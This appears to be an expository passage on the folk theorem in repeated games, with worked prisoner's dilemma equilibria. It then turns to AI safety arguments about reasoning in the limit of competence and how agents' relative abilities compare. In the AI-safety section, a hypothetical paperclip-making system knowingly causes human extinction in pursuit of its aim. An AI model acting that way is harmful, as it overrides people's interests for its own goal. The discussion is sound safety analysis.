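The theorem needs a measure of patience. Let δ be a number between 0 and 1 such that a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. An agent that gets u_t in round t, counting from 0, then has an average payoff of

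(1 − δ) · Σ_t δ^t · u_t

Two agents can reach many combinations of average payoffs by varying what they do from round to round. The folk theorem states that if δ is close enough to 1, any such combination that gives each agent more than its security value is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (With three or more agents, the relevant minimum for each agent is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it, which may be above its security value.)

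In the prisoner's dilemma used for tit-for-tat (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects), a player can guarantee 1 by always defecting, so its security value is 1. Suppose both players follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever". A player that keeps to the rule averages 3. A player that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. Keeping to the rule is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

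The same threat can sustain a very unequal arrangement. Suppose Row cooperates in every round and Column defects in every second round, and if either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. In the long run, Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. Row is most tempted to defect when Column is due to cooperate, because it would get 5 before the punishment starts. If Row keeps to the pattern, its payoffs from that round on are 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, with a discounted average of 3/(1 + δ). This is at least as much as the 5 − 4δ it would average by defecting when δ is about 0.84 or more. A sufficiently patient Row therefore accepts the arrangement, because defecting would leave it with even less.

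| Pattern of play | Row's long-run average | Column's long-run average | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | Any |
| Players take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Row always cooperates, Column defects every second round | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Column always cooperates, Row defects every second round | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

Many other patterns are possible. If the players are patient enough, Column can average almost 4.33 while Row gets barely more than 1. In each of these equilibria, both players are best responding to each other, so both have a perfect individual score, but joint welfare ranges from 1 to 3. Perfect individual rationality rules out averages below 1, but which of the remaining outcomes the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

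The theorem doesn't apply in this form if both players know which round is the last. Defecting is then best in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither player can use that round to reward or punish the other. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The theorem is also a poor fit for large crowds. Cardaliaguet and Rainer observe that it's unreasonable to expect many indistinguishable agents to keep watch on one another, as the threats in these equilibria require. They expect each agent to respond only to its own position and the distribution of the others.

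### Reasoning in the limit of competence

AI safety researchers sometimes simplify a problem by asking which parts of it would remain if a system had unlimited ability. Such a system wouldn't misunderstand what people want, because it could answer any clear question about human values better than people can. It would also know where its knowledge was unreliable, and it would explore carefully, since accidents would interfere with its own plans. A researcher interested only in such systems can set these problems aside.

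The simplification removes problems caused by carelessness and ignorance, which disappear in the limit, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from a system's aims. A system whose only aim is to make paperclips could know that people regard their own extinction as a bad side effect and still cause it.

In games, this reasoning lets us assume that no agent plays a dominated strategy when it knows the payoffs, or overlooks a better reply to moves it has correctly predicted. We can then conclude that each player in a two-player zero-sum game gets the value of the game, but only that each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gets at least 1 on average. We may also learn little about nearly perfect agents from results for perfect ones, since in some games a 1% loss of individual capability can eliminate almost all the joint welfare.

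A further objection is that taking every ability to the limit discards information about how the abilities compare. Two systems might both have power x, the first with wisdom x² and the second with wisdom √x. As x grows without limit, so do the power and wisdom of both systems. But when x is 10,000, the first has 10,000 times as much wisdom as power, while the second has only a hundredth as much wisdom as power. It would be reasonable to trust the first system far more, although the two look identical in the limit.

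This objection seems right even for a single system, which may learn to do something dangerous before it learns to do it safely. People are far better than chimpanzees at foreseeing accidents, but they also build far more dangerous things, so being much better than an earlier standard isn't necessarily enough. Clifton and colleagues therefore leave open whether AI systems that can start a damaging conflict could also avoid it.

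When agents interact, the outcome can depend entirely on how their abilities compare. Suppose the two firms become faster and faster at working out and announcing a binding output, and each can react to an announcement the other has already made. If A always needs half as much time as B, A leads and earns 18, and B earns 9. If B always needs half as much time as A, the profits are reversed. If they are equally fast, both may announce 6 at the same moment and earn nothing. The time each firm needs approaches zero in all three cases, so we can't tell which firm, if either, will lead just by knowing that both are almost infinitely fast.
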